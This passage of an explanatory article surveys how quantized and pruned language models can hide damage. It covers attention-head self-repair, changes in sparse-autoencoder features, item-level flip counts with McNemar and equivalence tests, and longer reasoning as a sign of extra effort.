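| Harm, backup and suppression heads fixed | 0.728 | 0.815 | 0.464 | 1.770 | 0.905 | 1.018 |

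In the 410M model, the harm was slightly negative when the other heads could respond, meaning the damaged model preferred "Mary" a little more strongly than the intact one did. With the same prompts and damage, but with the backup and suppression heads held fixed, the harm rose to 0.728, and almost the whole deficit reached the output. This is the best evidence in the study that the network's response was hiding the deficit.

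In the 12B model, the harm was already 0.581 logits, and holding both groups of heads fixed raised it to 1.018, more than the deficit itself. In the 2.8B model, the harm was twice the deficit. This is probably partly because later components also use the retrieval heads' output, so the damage spreads beyond the heads' direct contribution. The test may also add some harm, because it combines signals from a damaged and an undamaged run in a way that no real input would. The 1.4B column needs separate caution because holding the heads fixed also reduced the deficit there, to 0.707.

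The 12B model also shows how a small net figure can hide backup. After the damage, its surviving attention heads, excluding the suppression heads, together added only 0.07 logits to the margin, but holding 34 of these surviving heads fixed increased the harm by 0.30 logits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful changes partly cancel in the net figure, but they haven't tested this.

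### Larger models let more of the damage through

Small models repaired more of the damage than large ones. When Gupta and colleagues compared the Pythia models at the same deficit of 0.5 logits, the 410M model made up all of it, while the 12B model left about 0.38 uncorrected. This is partly because the larger model had less suppression to release. Copy-suppression heads normally take away about 1.1 logits in the 410M model, a quarter of its margin, and only 0.2 in the 12B model.

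Quantization gave a similar result. The share of the deficit that reached the output, $H/D$, rose from 0.55 in the 410M model to 0.91 in the 12B model, though not steadily. In Meta's OPT models, it rose from 0.41 at 125 million parameters to 0.98 at 6.7 billion.

$H/D$ measures the share of the damage that gets through, not the amount of damage, so it doesn't show that quantization hurts large models more. Gupta and colleagues wanted a deficit of 0.5 logits in every model, but with a reasonable calibration they couldn't reach it in two of them. In Pythia-2.8B, they fell short even after quantizing 170 retrieval heads to four bits. A large model might let nearly all of the damage through and still lose very little, because the quantizer did so little damage. In practice, if a small model keeps its score after compression, that is only weak evidence that a larger one from the same family will.

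The share varies even within one model. In Pythia-410M it was 0.55 in this comparison, but $0.54/1.70$, or about 0.32, in the badly calibrated experiment with ten heads. So we can't measure a model's repair rate once and use it to estimate the hidden part of every later loss.

The models also don't all repair the damage in the same way. In the test with fixed heads, released suppression recovered 0.583 logits in the 410M model. It recovered almost nothing in the 1B and 1.4B models, where backup heads compensated instead. At 1B, a single head supplied at least 90% of the helpful attention response. There is only one trained model of each size, so some of these differences could be due to chance in training.

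### How far these results apply

All of Gupta's evidence comes from one task, with sentences built from 30 templates. Finding a name in the previous clause is among the simplest language tasks, and researchers have studied it so thoroughly that they know which heads to damage. Nobody has a comparable list of heads for writing a legal summary or fixing a bug. The Pythia and OPT models are also old and small by current standards.

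Gupta and colleagues simulated quantization by changing only the retrieval heads and leaving everything else at full precision. A real quantizer normally changes weights throughout the model, including those in the components that would have to compensate.

Their pruning experiments come a little closer, because they switched off half of all the attention heads (though never the copy-suppression heads). When the selection happened to include many of the main retrieval heads, the network still repaired part of the deficit, but larger models repaired less of it. With ordinary random selections, average repair varied around zero and showed no trend with model size. Often there was no net compensation, and sometimes the output fell by more than the lost contributions. Most real compression also spreads damage over the network without singling out the retrieval heads. The results in which the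 deficit nearly vanishes from the output come from damage aimed at a few heads.

A more basic worry is that some apparent repair may be a side effect of ablation itself, which is an unnatural kind of damage. Rushing and Nanda point out that ablation can put a network into internal states that no input could produce, and that training did not prepare it to handle. They recommend against replacing a head's output with zeros, because that changes the size of the running sum most. Wang and colleagues also got noisy results from zeros and used average outputs instead. Gupta and colleagues did use zeros, but they list the effect of the rescaling separately, and in GPT-2 XL it was only 0.14 of the 0.97 logits repaired. The quantization results address more of this worry, since those heads kept running on slightly altered weights.

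There is good evidence that a network can hide damage to a known component, and the test with fixed heads shows how this happens. But there is no good way yet to estimate how much damage a particular compressed model is hiding on an ordinary benchmark.

### Where the comparison with patients fails

Self-repair happens while the model computes a single token, whereas a stroke patient takes weeks or months to learn to look left. The model's weights don't change afterwards, so it doesn't get better at compensating with practice. Everything that compensates for the damage was already in the model beforehand. The closest thing to rehabilitation is further training, such as the retraining that sometimes follows pruning.

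GB took longer on some tests and did worse when something else needed her attention. Self-repair can't slow a network down in this way, because the network carries out the same number of operations for each token whether or not its backup heads contribute. If a quantized model writes longer reasoning, the extra length comes from a process other than self-repair.

There is also no reason to think that the network is trying to get the answer right the way a patient is. Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed the repair was intentional, but changed their minds about part of it when they discovered how much the rescaling contributed. They now favour the idea that many layers each make a small correction to the current best guess. If an early head fails to supply the name, a later head that can supply it still has that correction to make. They call this hypothesis speculative and cite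 evidence against it, such as that some kinds of head don't seem to have any backup.

Compensation is easier to study in models than in patients because an experimenter can hold one particular head at its output from before the damage, leave the rest alone, and run the same prompt again. The researchers who flashed visual noise at patients could only hope to disturb the help coming from the intact hemisphere.

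### Changes in features and explanations

Few evaluators know which attention heads produce the ability they care about. Some researchers have instead looked for general signs that a model's internals have changed.

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the running sum into thousands of separate features. Ideally, each feature is active for one recognisable kind of content. Duan ran the same text through Google's Gemma-2-2B before and after quantization and measured how closely each feature's activity matched between the two runs. Features with a correlation above 0.9 counted as surviving, those from 0.5 to 0.9 as degraded, and those below 0.5 as damaged.

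Quantizing the model to seven bits degraded 18.7% of the active features and damaged none. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved by 5.65%. Someone who checked only perplexity would have thought the quantized model was slightly better than the original.

The 18.7% figure depends on the cutoff Duan chose. In a smaller model at six bits, 80% of features survived with a cutoff of 0.8, and 44% with a cutoff of 0.95. Perplexity was unreliable here too. At six bits, Gemma's perplexity was 4% worse when Duan measured it on short blocks of text and 3.5% better when the model had more context. The improvement at seven bits appeared with both methods. Comparing the unquantized model with itself produced no spurious damage, so the features did change, but Duan didn't test whether the change affected the model's behavior.

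Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, investigated whether such changes matter. They sorted features by how well they survived pruning, then removed single features from each group and measured the effect on the model's predictions. Removing a feature that survived well had almost the same effect as removing one that survived badly, and the difference was never more than 1.2%. On the face of it, how well a feature survives pruning is unrelated to its importance.

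But this result leaves open whether damaged features matter, because error from the autoencoder may have hidden a difference between the two groups. To remove a feature, they passed the running sum through the autoencoder and put the reconstruction back into the model. In the unpruned Gemma 3 model, the reconstruction missed about 37% of the variation. If they then compared the result with the untouched model, as their description suggests, each measurement includes that large error, and removing a single feature would hardly change it.

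Feature damage and lost ability may also follow different patterns, which is another reason not to equate them. Borobia and colleagues found that rarely active features survive pruning far better than frequently active ones. In one condition, 76% of the rarest fifth survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. Duan saw a similar tendency under quantization. Yet the heavily quantized small models in *Saying, Not Knowing* lost more of their knowledge of rare words than of common ones. These studies used different models, and a rare feature isn't the same thing as a rare word. Still, someone who used feature survival to predict which knowledge would suffer could easily have got it backwards.

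Attribution methods estimate which parts of an input a model relied on. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, applied two of them to five image classifiers before and after quantization. One method, LIME, alters small parts of a picture and records how the prediction changes. For EfficientNet-B0, the LIME maps before and after 8-bit quantization had a correlation of only 0.228, although the model's accuracy remained competitive. For DenseNet161, the correlation was 0.987, so LIME can give nearly the same map twice when the model has hardly changed.

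EfficientNet-B0 may therefore have been using different parts of the pictures to reach the same answers. This isn't necessarily a loss. Rabbi and colleagues also covered the regions that each map marked as important and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. The quantized models' maps did about as well on this test as the originals', so they still marked regions that mattered. The tasks, telling pizza from steak and bikes from bicycles, were also very easy. In one example, EfficientNet-B0's confidence in its answer fell from 0.924 to 0.539, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing between two classes. This is only one picture, but it suggests that confidence, which is much simpler to measure than an attribution map, would have shown that something was wrong.

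None of the five classifiers was a transformer. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) studied the explanations language models give when prompted to identify which parts of the input mattered. Quantization made these explanations less faithful on average, especially in smaller models. The quantized models may reach their answers differently, or they may only be worse at describing how they reach them.

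To show that a changed feature is a deficit, researchers would have to restore its old values in the changed model and see whether the answers improve. Duan names causal tests of this general kind as the next step.

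## Comparing the changed model with the original, item by item

An evaluator who can't look inside a model can still compare its answers with the reference model's, one test item at a time. This paired comparison should come first because it takes the least work, needing only the benchmark runs that produced the two scores. It separately counts the gains and losses that a score adds together.

### Setting up a fair comparison

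The two runs should differ only in the model. They need the same prompts (including any worked examples), rule for extracting the answer, sampling settings, software, and hardware.

Two examples from Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show why. A 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B scored 17.7% across five benchmarks on which the original scored 57.2%. The drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the same model in a different program, so they attribute most of the original drop to a bug in the first program. They also had to leave out a mathematics benchmark for this model because the software misread the original's answers and scored it close to zero. If a scoring error already makes the original fail a test, that test can't reveal a loss in the changed model.

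The next step is to run the reference model twice on the same items. The share of items whose result changes between the two runs is the noise floor. It can be above zero even when the model always picks its most likely token. Computers round off after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers slightly affects the sum. That order depends on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is processing at the time.

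Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on 25,282 items with the same command, and 1.3% of the results changed. No results changed on four of the six benchmarks, but 6.6% changed on MATH, a set of competition problems. This is probably because the model writes out a long solution to each problem, so one different token near the start can alter everything after it. Models that write long reasoning may be noisier still. Kübler and colleagues cite a study by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which such models' accuracy varied by up to 9% between supposedly equivalent setups.

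The noise floor also depends on what varies between the runs. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the plain rerun changed 0.55% of results, but moving the model from eight processors to one changed 6.65%. If the changed model has to run on different hardware from the reference, the evaluator should also measure the floor between the two hardware setups. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which tests small compressed models that choose between options, measures the floor by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and item orders.

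Finally, before seeing the changed model's results, the evaluator should decide how large a loss would be acceptable, because someone who sets the limit afterwards can always choose one that the model passes. The right limit depends on the use. A two-point loss might be fine for a program that suggests film titles but far too much for one that checks drug doses.

### Counting both kinds of flip

A flip is an item whose answer changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, between the reference and the changed model. Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) introduced this measure for compressed models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They quantized ten Llama, Yi and Qwen models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using up to six methods each. The table gives their MMLU results for five chat models with one 8-bit and one 4-bit method.

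| Model | Original accuracy | 8-bit: change in points | 8-bit: flips | 4-bit: change in points | 4-bit: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 47.21% | −0.30 | 4.15% | −0.58 | 8.26% |
| Llama2-13B | 53.54% | −0.10 | 3.35% | −0.14 | 6.49% |
| Llama2-70B | 63.17% | −0.55 | 3.32% | −0.45 | 4.26% |
| Yi-6B | 62.95% | 0.00 | 3.62% | −1.53 | 9.36% |
| Yi-34B | 74.89% | +0.05 | 2.51% | −1.71 | 7.05% |

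The 8-bit Yi-6B had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but about 1.8% of its answers had gone from right to wrong and another 1.8% from wrong to right. Such flips were more common when a model had to write out its working. On GSM8K's word problems, the 4-bit Llama2-70B chat model scored 0.9 points higher than the original, although 18.3% of the items had flipped.

Quantization doesn't always have this effect. A different 8-bit method, which left the model's intermediate results at 16 bits, flipped at most 1.4% of these five models' MMLU answers. When Dutta and colleagues pruned Llama2-13B by removing more and more of its last layers, flips increased almost linearly while accuracy barely changed.

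These counts leave out wrong answers that changed to a different wrong answer. Including them would raise the multiple-choice figures by 20 to 40%. *Sirius-Tiamat* includes them because it counts any change in the model's top option. Flip rates from different studies therefore aren't always comparable.

### Why the gains and losses nearly cancel

It seems odd that damaging a model corrects almost as many answers as it spoils, since a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one.

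Wrong answers change more often than right ones, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. A small disturbance is more likely to swap two options when their probabilities are close. Llama2-70B's average gap on MMLU was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A 4-bit method harsher than the one in the table changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

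For every 1,000 questions, the original model got about 632 right and 368 wrong. Quantization turned 32 of the right answers wrong. It also changed 49 of the wrong answers, and 24 of those happened to become right. The net loss was only 8 questions, or 0.8 percentage points.

Dutta and colleagues produced the same pattern without compression by adding small random numbers to the weights of Llama3-8B. Its accuracy on GSM8K went from 49.39% to 48.97%, with 8.23% flips. With more noise, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, went from 53.24% to 53.49%, with 6.05% flips. Random noise contains no knowledge, so a wrong answer that becomes right after compression isn't evidence that the model has learned or repaired anything.

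Noise is this harmless only in small amounts. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) compared the rounding error of 4-bit quantization with random noise of the same overall size. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 79.9% on an easy science test after rounding, but only about 68% with noise. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 38.6% with one draw of the noise and 33.4% with another. Using random noise as a yardstick for compression damage therefore requires several draws.

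### Flips between biased and unbiased answers

Other averages can hide flips in the same way. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) reports the results of 13 social bias tests on 50 models, made by quantizing ten models in five ways each. In one test, BBQ, the model reads a question about people from different groups without enough information to answer it. The unbiased response is that the answer can't be determined.

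Even where the overall bias score didn't change significantly, 13 to 14% of responses on BBQ and on a word-association test flipped between biased and unbiased, as did 21% in a test made of longer conversations. The 21% figure is less certain than the others, and some of it may be noise. Another model classified the replies in the conversations as biased or unbiased, and on two of the other free-text tests its classifications showed many changes that weren't real. Hua and colleagues also relied on settings that should make a model's output repeatable, but such settings didn't always work in experiments by Kübler and colleagues.

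Most of the flips occurred where the original model was uncertain. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty from 0 to 1 by how evenly a model spread its probability over the options. When uncertainty was above 0.66, 10 to 20% of responses flipped, depending on the test, compared with fewer than 2% on most tests when it was below 0.33. When they trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it, more of its responses flipped, which suggests that uncertainty is one cause of flips.

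The flips affected groups differently. Averaged over all the models, biased answers on BBQ fell by 1.1% for short people and rose by 1.6% for men. In the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, they fell by 10.3% for short people and rose by 7% for men.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an evaluator decides that a loss of up to two percentage points is acceptable, then gives 1,000 questions to a reference model and its quantized version.

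| | Changed model right | Changed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference right** | 630 | 70 |
| **Reference wrong** | 65 | 235 |

The reference model gets 700 questions right and the changed model gets 695, so the net change is −0.5 points. Between the two models, 135 questions (13.5%) flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The usual test for such a table is McNemar's, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the items on which the models agree, since these can't favour either one. If neither model is better, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $b$ flips from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the test statistic is

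$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(70-65)^2}{70+65}=\frac{25}{135}\approx 0.19 .$$

The changed model shows no significant loss, since the test statistic is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the conventional 5% level. Two equally good models would produce a difference at least this large about two times in three.

Reporting this as "no loss" would be a mistake, because the test assumes that the models are equally good unless there is strong evidence against it. A small set of questions rarely provides such evidence, so an evaluator could make almost any model pass by using too few. Kübler and colleagues give a formula for how often the one-sided version of the test, which looks only for losses, will detect a loss of a given size. With 1,000 questions and 13.5% flips, it would miss a true loss of two points nearly half the time.

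To show that a loss is acceptably small, the evaluator has to estimate how large it could plausibly be. The standard error of the change, from the variance formula that Kübler and colleagues derive, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_b+p_c-(p_b-p_c)^2}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.135-0.005^2}{1000}}\approx 0.0116 ,$$

where $p_b$ and $p_c$ are the two kinds of flip as shares of all $N$ items. That is 1.16 percentage points. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of −0.5, so it runs from about −2.4 to +1.4 points.

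The two models count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval lies within the margin, here between −2 and +2. The interval is 90% because an equivalence test checks each end separately at the 5% level. This interval extends below −2, so the evaluator has shown neither a loss nor equivalence. The result is the same if only losses matter, because the lower end still has to be above −2.

More questions would settle the matter. The next table keeps the same flip rates and changes only the number of items.

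| Items | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | McNemar's statistic | 90% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70 | 65 | 0.19 | −2.4 to +1.4 |
| 4,000 | 280 | 260 | 0.74 | −1.5 to +0.5 |
| 25,000 | 1,750 | 1,625 | 4.63 | −0.9 to −0.1 |

With 4,000 items, the difference is still not significant, but the interval lies within two points of zero, which shows equivalence. With 25,000, the loss is significant but smaller than the margin, so the model has almost certainly got slightly worse, by an amount the evaluator had already decided to accept.

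Pairing the answers makes these intervals much narrower. With only the two scores, 70.0% and 69.5%, we would have to treat them as coming from separate sets of 1,000 questions, and the interval would run from about −3.9 to +2.9. But the calculation assumes the items are independent. If a benchmark asks ten questions about each passage, a model that misreads one passage may get all ten wrong, and the true interval is wider.

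### Flips show change, not loss

Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should behave like the original, so flips are a fault even if accuracy holds. They also looked for harm in longer answers by having GPT-4 grade replies to 80 two-part questions on a ten-point scale. The original Llama2-70B chat model averaged 7.43, and two quantized versions averaged 7.06 and 7.02, although each had lost less than a point on MMLU. These results suggest harm, but only weakly. One quantized 13B model scored higher than its original, 6.86 against 6.52. They attribute this to inaccurate grading, which could also explain part of the 70B model's drop. They describe flips as only a warning that behaviour has changed.

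Kübler and colleagues show that the direction of the flips matters as well as their number. They compared two 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The first stored the weights in eight bits, and 8.7% of its answers flipped, 1,095 from right to wrong and 1,106 from wrong to right. The second kept the original weights but stored the model's working memory of the text in eight bits. Its flip rate was almost the same, 9.0%, but 1,241 answers went from right to wrong and only 1,042 from wrong to right, a loss of 0.79 points that is very unlikely to be chance. A rule that rejected any model with more than 5% flips would have rejected both versions, and a rule that accepted any loss under two points would have accepted both.

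### Are flips only noise on uncertain items?

Flips may be mostly harmless, because they happen mostly on questions where the reference model was close to guessing, and so swap one lucky guess for another. Much of the evidence above supports this explanation, but an evaluator can test whether it accounts for all the flips in a particular model.

The simplest test compares the flip rate with the noise floor. In the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, 13.3% of the answers flipped on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Rerunning the original model changed no answers, and moving it to other hardware changed at most 1.3%, so quantization clearly caused most of the flips. They did little net harm on this benchmark because 395 answers went from right to wrong and 370 went from wrong to right.

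The evaluator can also split the flips by the reference's confidence. Kübler and colleagues did something similar to save money on evaluation. They ran the original model ten times on a large exam, MMLU-Pro, with a little randomness in its choice of tokens, and identified the questions that it got right every time or wrong every time. They suggest dropping these questions because they rarely flip and so reveal little about a loss. Yet they accounted for 356 of the 4-bit model's 2,472 flips, or about one in seven. For someone looking for hidden damage, the questions that the original always got right are worth keeping, since a wrong answer there is hard to dismiss as bad luck. The evaluator should split the flips in the reference's own rerun the same way, to show how many of its reliable answers the reference loses without any change.

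Losses may also cluster in one subject, where dilution can hide them in the overall score. The same 4-bit model lost 1.7 points overall but 4.0 on MATH, where 573 answers became wrong and 371 became right. An 8-bit version lost 0.1 points overall, which is not significant, but on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 17 of its answers became wrong and only 4 became right. If the flips were only changes in which guesses happened to be right, they should be roughly balanced in every subject.

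Anyone who looks through enough subjects will find one that seems bad by chance. Kübler and colleagues therefore simulate coin tosses for all the benchmarks together and count how often the worst one looks as bad as the one observed. For the GPQA result, this happened in about 1.4% of simulations. Even that could be luck, because they tested 13 compressed models. Another 8-bit version of the same model lost 25 correct answers on GPQA and gained 39. When errors cluster in one subject, it is sensible to write new questions on that subject and test both models again.

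### Cancelling is not compensating

When gains cancel losses, the average score holds steady and hides damage that has reached the model's output. This is not compensation, because nothing in the model has made up for the lost answers. In the worked example, 70 questions went wrong, and a user who asks one of them gets no benefit from the 65 that improved.

When a changed model truly compensates for damage, it still gets the same question right, perhaps after longer reasoning, so there is no flip to count. A damaged Pythia model that still answers "Mary" looks unharmed in a paired comparison, no matter how much of the margin its other heads restored. In the worked example, any compensated deficits would be among the 630 questions that both models answered correctly, which McNemar's test ignores.

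## Signs of extra effort behind right answers

When both models answer a question correctly, the changed model may still show damage by writing more reasoning, making more tool calls or retrying more often. Similarly, the stroke patients who passed the paper tests were often slow. Most benchmark software records the length of each answer, but evaluators seldom compare the lengths.

### Why effort can change when output hardly does

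When a window leaks in a house with a thermostat, the temperature barely drops, but the fuel bill goes up. The simplest mathematical version of this is a feedback loop with a target output of 1. A controller measures the shortfall, $1-y$, and multiplies it by a constant $K$ to set the effort, $u$. A working part then turns effort into output, $y = gu$, where $g$ is the part's strength. Solving these equations gives

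$$y=\frac{gK}{1+gK}, \qquad u=\frac{K}{1+gK}.$$

Let $K = 50$. When the part is intact ($g = 1$), the output is 0.980 and the effort is 0.98. When the part loses half its strength ($g = 0.5$), the output is 0.962 and the effort is 1.92. Someone who measured only the output would see a drop of less than 2%, even though the effort almost doubled. If the effort had stayed at 0.98, the output would have fallen to 0.49.

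The loop is only an illustration, and it differs from a language model in three ways. During a test, nothing inside a language model measures how far its answer is from the right one. Self-repair takes no extra computing, so it leaves no sign of extra effort. The loop is also built so that extra effort keeps its output up, whereas the extra text a damaged model writes may or may not be what keeps its answers right.

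### How much longer quantized models reason

Lian, Krichene and colleagues measured the extra text in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*. They quantized reasoning models to four and three bits by several methods and gave each version 100 questions per benchmark, or all 30 for AIME25, a set of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition for American high school students. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to 0, so the model always took the most likely one. Their measure is the token inflation ratio,

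$$\text{inflation}=\frac{\bar{\ell}_{\text{changed}}-\bar{\ell}_{\text{reference}}}{\bar{\ell}_{\text{reference}}}\times 100\%,$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average number of reasoning tokens per question on one benchmark.

The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, after a method called HQQ reduced its weights to three bits each. MBPP and LiveCodeBench are programming tests.

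| Benchmark | Reference accuracy | 3-bit accuracy | Reference tokens | 3-bit tokens | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.0% | 1,139 | 2,508 | +120% |
| BBH | 87.0% | 84.0% | 2,674 | 7,392 | +176% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 70.0% | 54.0% | 7,796 | 16,599 | +113% |
| MBPP | 92.0% | 66.0% | 4,692 | 54,018 | +1,051% |
| LiveCodeBench | 15.0% | 9.0% | 13,459 | 49,690 | +269% |
| AIME25 | 76.7% | 26.7% | 21,307 | 26,038 | +22% |

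On GSM8K, the 3-bit model got one fewer question right out of 100 than the reference. Its average on three general tests of common sense and knowledge fell by 1.0 point. An evaluator who ran only those four tests would probably have approved the model. But on AIME25, it solved only 8 of the 30 problems, compared with 23 for the reference. The length of its GSM8K answers was a warning sign of this damage, even though its accuracy there had barely changed.

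The warning is unreliable, however. A different 3-bit method, ParoQuant, raised the length on GSM8K by only 9% and the accuracy by two points, yet the model solved only 13 of the AIME25 problems, ten fewer than the reference. A third method, GPTQ, raised the length by 28%, but the model solved only four fewer AIME25 problems. Harder tests are therefore useful even when the length rises only slightly, though a large rise is an added reason to run them.

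Reasoning length can also stop rising while accuracy falls sharply. On a test of multi-step tool use, Qwen3-4B scored 52.1% at 16 bits, using 6,556 reasoning tokens. Quantized with GPTQ, it scored 50.9% with 7,425 tokens at four bits and 31.4% with 7,455 tokens at three. Lian and colleagues capped reasoning at 4,096 tokens per step in this test, which may have kept the 3-bit model from writing more.

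Extra text takes time to generate, whatever its purpose. Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds to complete BBH at 16 bits and 292 seconds at 4 bits, even though the 4-bit software produces tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. On a busy server, reasoning that was 10% longer raised the wait for the slowest tenth of requests from 1,050 seconds to 1,400.

### One runaway answer can double an average

The GSM8K average rose by 1,369 tokens, or 136,900 tokens over the 100 questions. One answer of about 138,000 tokens would account for the whole increase, even if the other 99 stayed the same length. This is possible because Qwen3-4B supports up to 256,000 tokens.

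Temperature 0 makes repetitive loops more likely. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that reasoning models often repeat the same text at low temperatures. The developer Qwen, in its notes on a closely related model, tells users not to use temperature 0 for reasoning because it can cause "endless repetitions".

The MBPP result looks a lot like looping. MBPP consists mostly of basic programming exercises, so an average of 54,018 tokens is hard to explain otherwise. About twenty answers that ran to the token limit would be enough to produce that average, and the model also lost 26 points of accuracy on the benchmark. This is a guess from the averages, since the paper gives no medians.

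Looping can't explain all of the extra reasoning. When Lian and colleagues plotted each MBPP exercise separately for GPTQ at three bits, most took more reasoning steps than before quantization. An evaluator can easily check whether a few looping answers account for an increase by reporting the median as well as the mean. The median hardly moves if one answer in 100 loops, but it doubles if every answer doubles in length.

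Another good summary is the geometric mean of each question's ratio, which gives one extreme answer much less weight than the ordinary average does. In the extreme GSM8K case, with one runaway answer and 99 unchanged, the ordinary average rises by 120% and the geometric mean by about 5%.

### Pruned models that write more and still finish

A pruning study by Jing, Kang and colleagues (October 2026), *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long-Short Contrastive Pruning*, avoids the looping problem. They removed about 20% of the weights in the layers of a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, all from the MLPs, and ran all 1,319 GSM8K problems four times each at the higher temperature of 0.6. Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.7%, while average reasoning length rose from 386 tokens to 799.

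Nearly all of the increase came from answers that finished normally, whose average length rose from 380 to 751 tokens after pruning. As with Qwen3-4B, the damage was much clearer on harder problems. The pruned model lost 14 points on two years of AIME problems.

They also split MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by how much reasoning the unpruned model needed. On the half that needed the least, the pruned model wrote about 20% more and lost no accuracy. On the fifth that needed the most, it wrote 16% more and lost 10.5 points of accuracy. The extra length was similar in both groups, so an evaluator could not have used length alone to identify the problems where accuracy was at risk.

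Running time can substitute for token counts when nobody has saved them. In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) set 30% of a 14-billion-parameter model's weights to zero. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 94.1% to 93.6%, a difference of two or three problems, but the test took 67 minutes instead of 50. When they removed half the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 74.4% and the time rose from 23 minutes to 135. Time is a cruder measure than tokens because it also depends on the hardware, and a few very long answers can hold up a whole run.

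### Why some studies find no lengthening

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, April 2025) reports that quantized models do not write longer outputs, "contrary to expectations". The paper's detailed results remove most of the apparent conflict with the results above. Output lengths stayed close to the original model's in settings that lost little accuracy, such as 4-bit weights. Models, especially small ones, tended to write more with 3-bit weights, or when the weights, the intermediate results and the working memory of the text were all stored at four bits.

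*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. With 4-bit weights, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote about as much as it did before quantization. With 3-bit AWQ quantization, its average response on MATH-500 grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%. Across 28 combinations of model and quantization, the versions that lost the most accuracy tended to have the largest increases in response length, with a rank correlation of −0.73.

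That correlation limits how useful length is for finding hidden damage. Most of the large increases come from models whose scores had already collapsed, and the scores alone are enough to reject those models. Length is informative in cases like GSM8K, where it rises a lot while accuracy barely changes, but these cases are less common.

Results at four bits still differ slightly. Lian and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's reasoning became 5 to 12% longer on average with the four better methods, and 43% longer with the crudest one, which rounds each weight to the nearest available value. Even the smaller increases exceed the 2 to 3% reported in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, which left out long failed attempts.

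Some of these differences may be noise. If we treat the 19% variation between runs in that study as a standard deviation, the error is about 27% for the change on a single question and about 2.7% for the average change over 100 questions. With 100 questions, we can therefore detect a 10% increase but not a 3% one, which would take about 1,000 questions. This calculation leaves out runaway answers, which would make the error larger.

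### Does the extra text keep the answers right?

When a longer answer is still correct, the extra text could be compensation or useless repetition. The token count and score would be the same either way.

Lian and colleagues sorted the questions by whether the 16-bit Qwen3-30B had answered them correctly. Quantization lengthened the reasoning mainly on questions the original model got right. On questions it got wrong, the reasoning grew less and sometimes became shorter. They suggest the quantized model compensates by using the extra steps to preserve an answer the original could already reach.

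There is a statistical reason to doubt this. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than right ones. The questions that the original got wrong therefore tend to be ones on which it happened to write unusually much, and a second run on them will probably be shorter, even with the same model. To test for this effect, an evaluator could run the original again, perhaps on different hardware, and see whether its change in length differs in the same way between the questions it first got right and those it first got wrong. Also, the extra text didn't always preserve the answer, since the quantized model got wrong some questions that the original got right.

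Lotfi and colleagues offer an explanation that involves no compensation. They gave the original and the 3-bit version the same text at each step and compared the two models' probabilities for the next token. The models disagreed most where the original was uncertain, and the tokens with the largest disagreements included "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". The models agreed most on mathematical symbols and formatting. When a model is unsure how to continue, a small disturbance can make it write "Wait" and then start another line of reasoning, whether or not it needs one.

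The 3-bit model with 1.5 billion parameters got 265 of the 500 MATH-500 problems wrong. In 139 of these failures, it reached the right answer and then abandoned it. The original model did this 19 times. Another language model classified the errors, after the researchers adjusted its instructions until its labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time.

They then made 50 such hesitation words less likely by subtracting a fixed amount from their logits. The 3-bit model's average response on MATH-500 fell from 23,400 tokens to 12,900, and its accuracy rose from 47.0% to 61.2%. Penalizing 50 random tokens instead changed almost nothing. Much of the extra text was therefore not helping this model, and some of it was making the answers worse.

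That model was badly damaged. A more relevant case is a seven-billion-parameter model, quantized in the same way, that nearly kept its score. It scored 91.2% on MATH-500, two points below its original, but wrote 4,800 tokens on average where the original wrote 3,900. With the penalty, it averaged 4,000 tokens and scored 90.2%, a drop of five problems out of 500 that could easily be chance. On GSM8K, the penalty shortened its reasoning from 2,100 tokens to 1,800 and left accuracy unchanged. Most of the added text seems to have been unnecessary. However, the researchers report each model at the penalty strength that worked best for it, which makes the results look somewhat better than an evaluator should expect.

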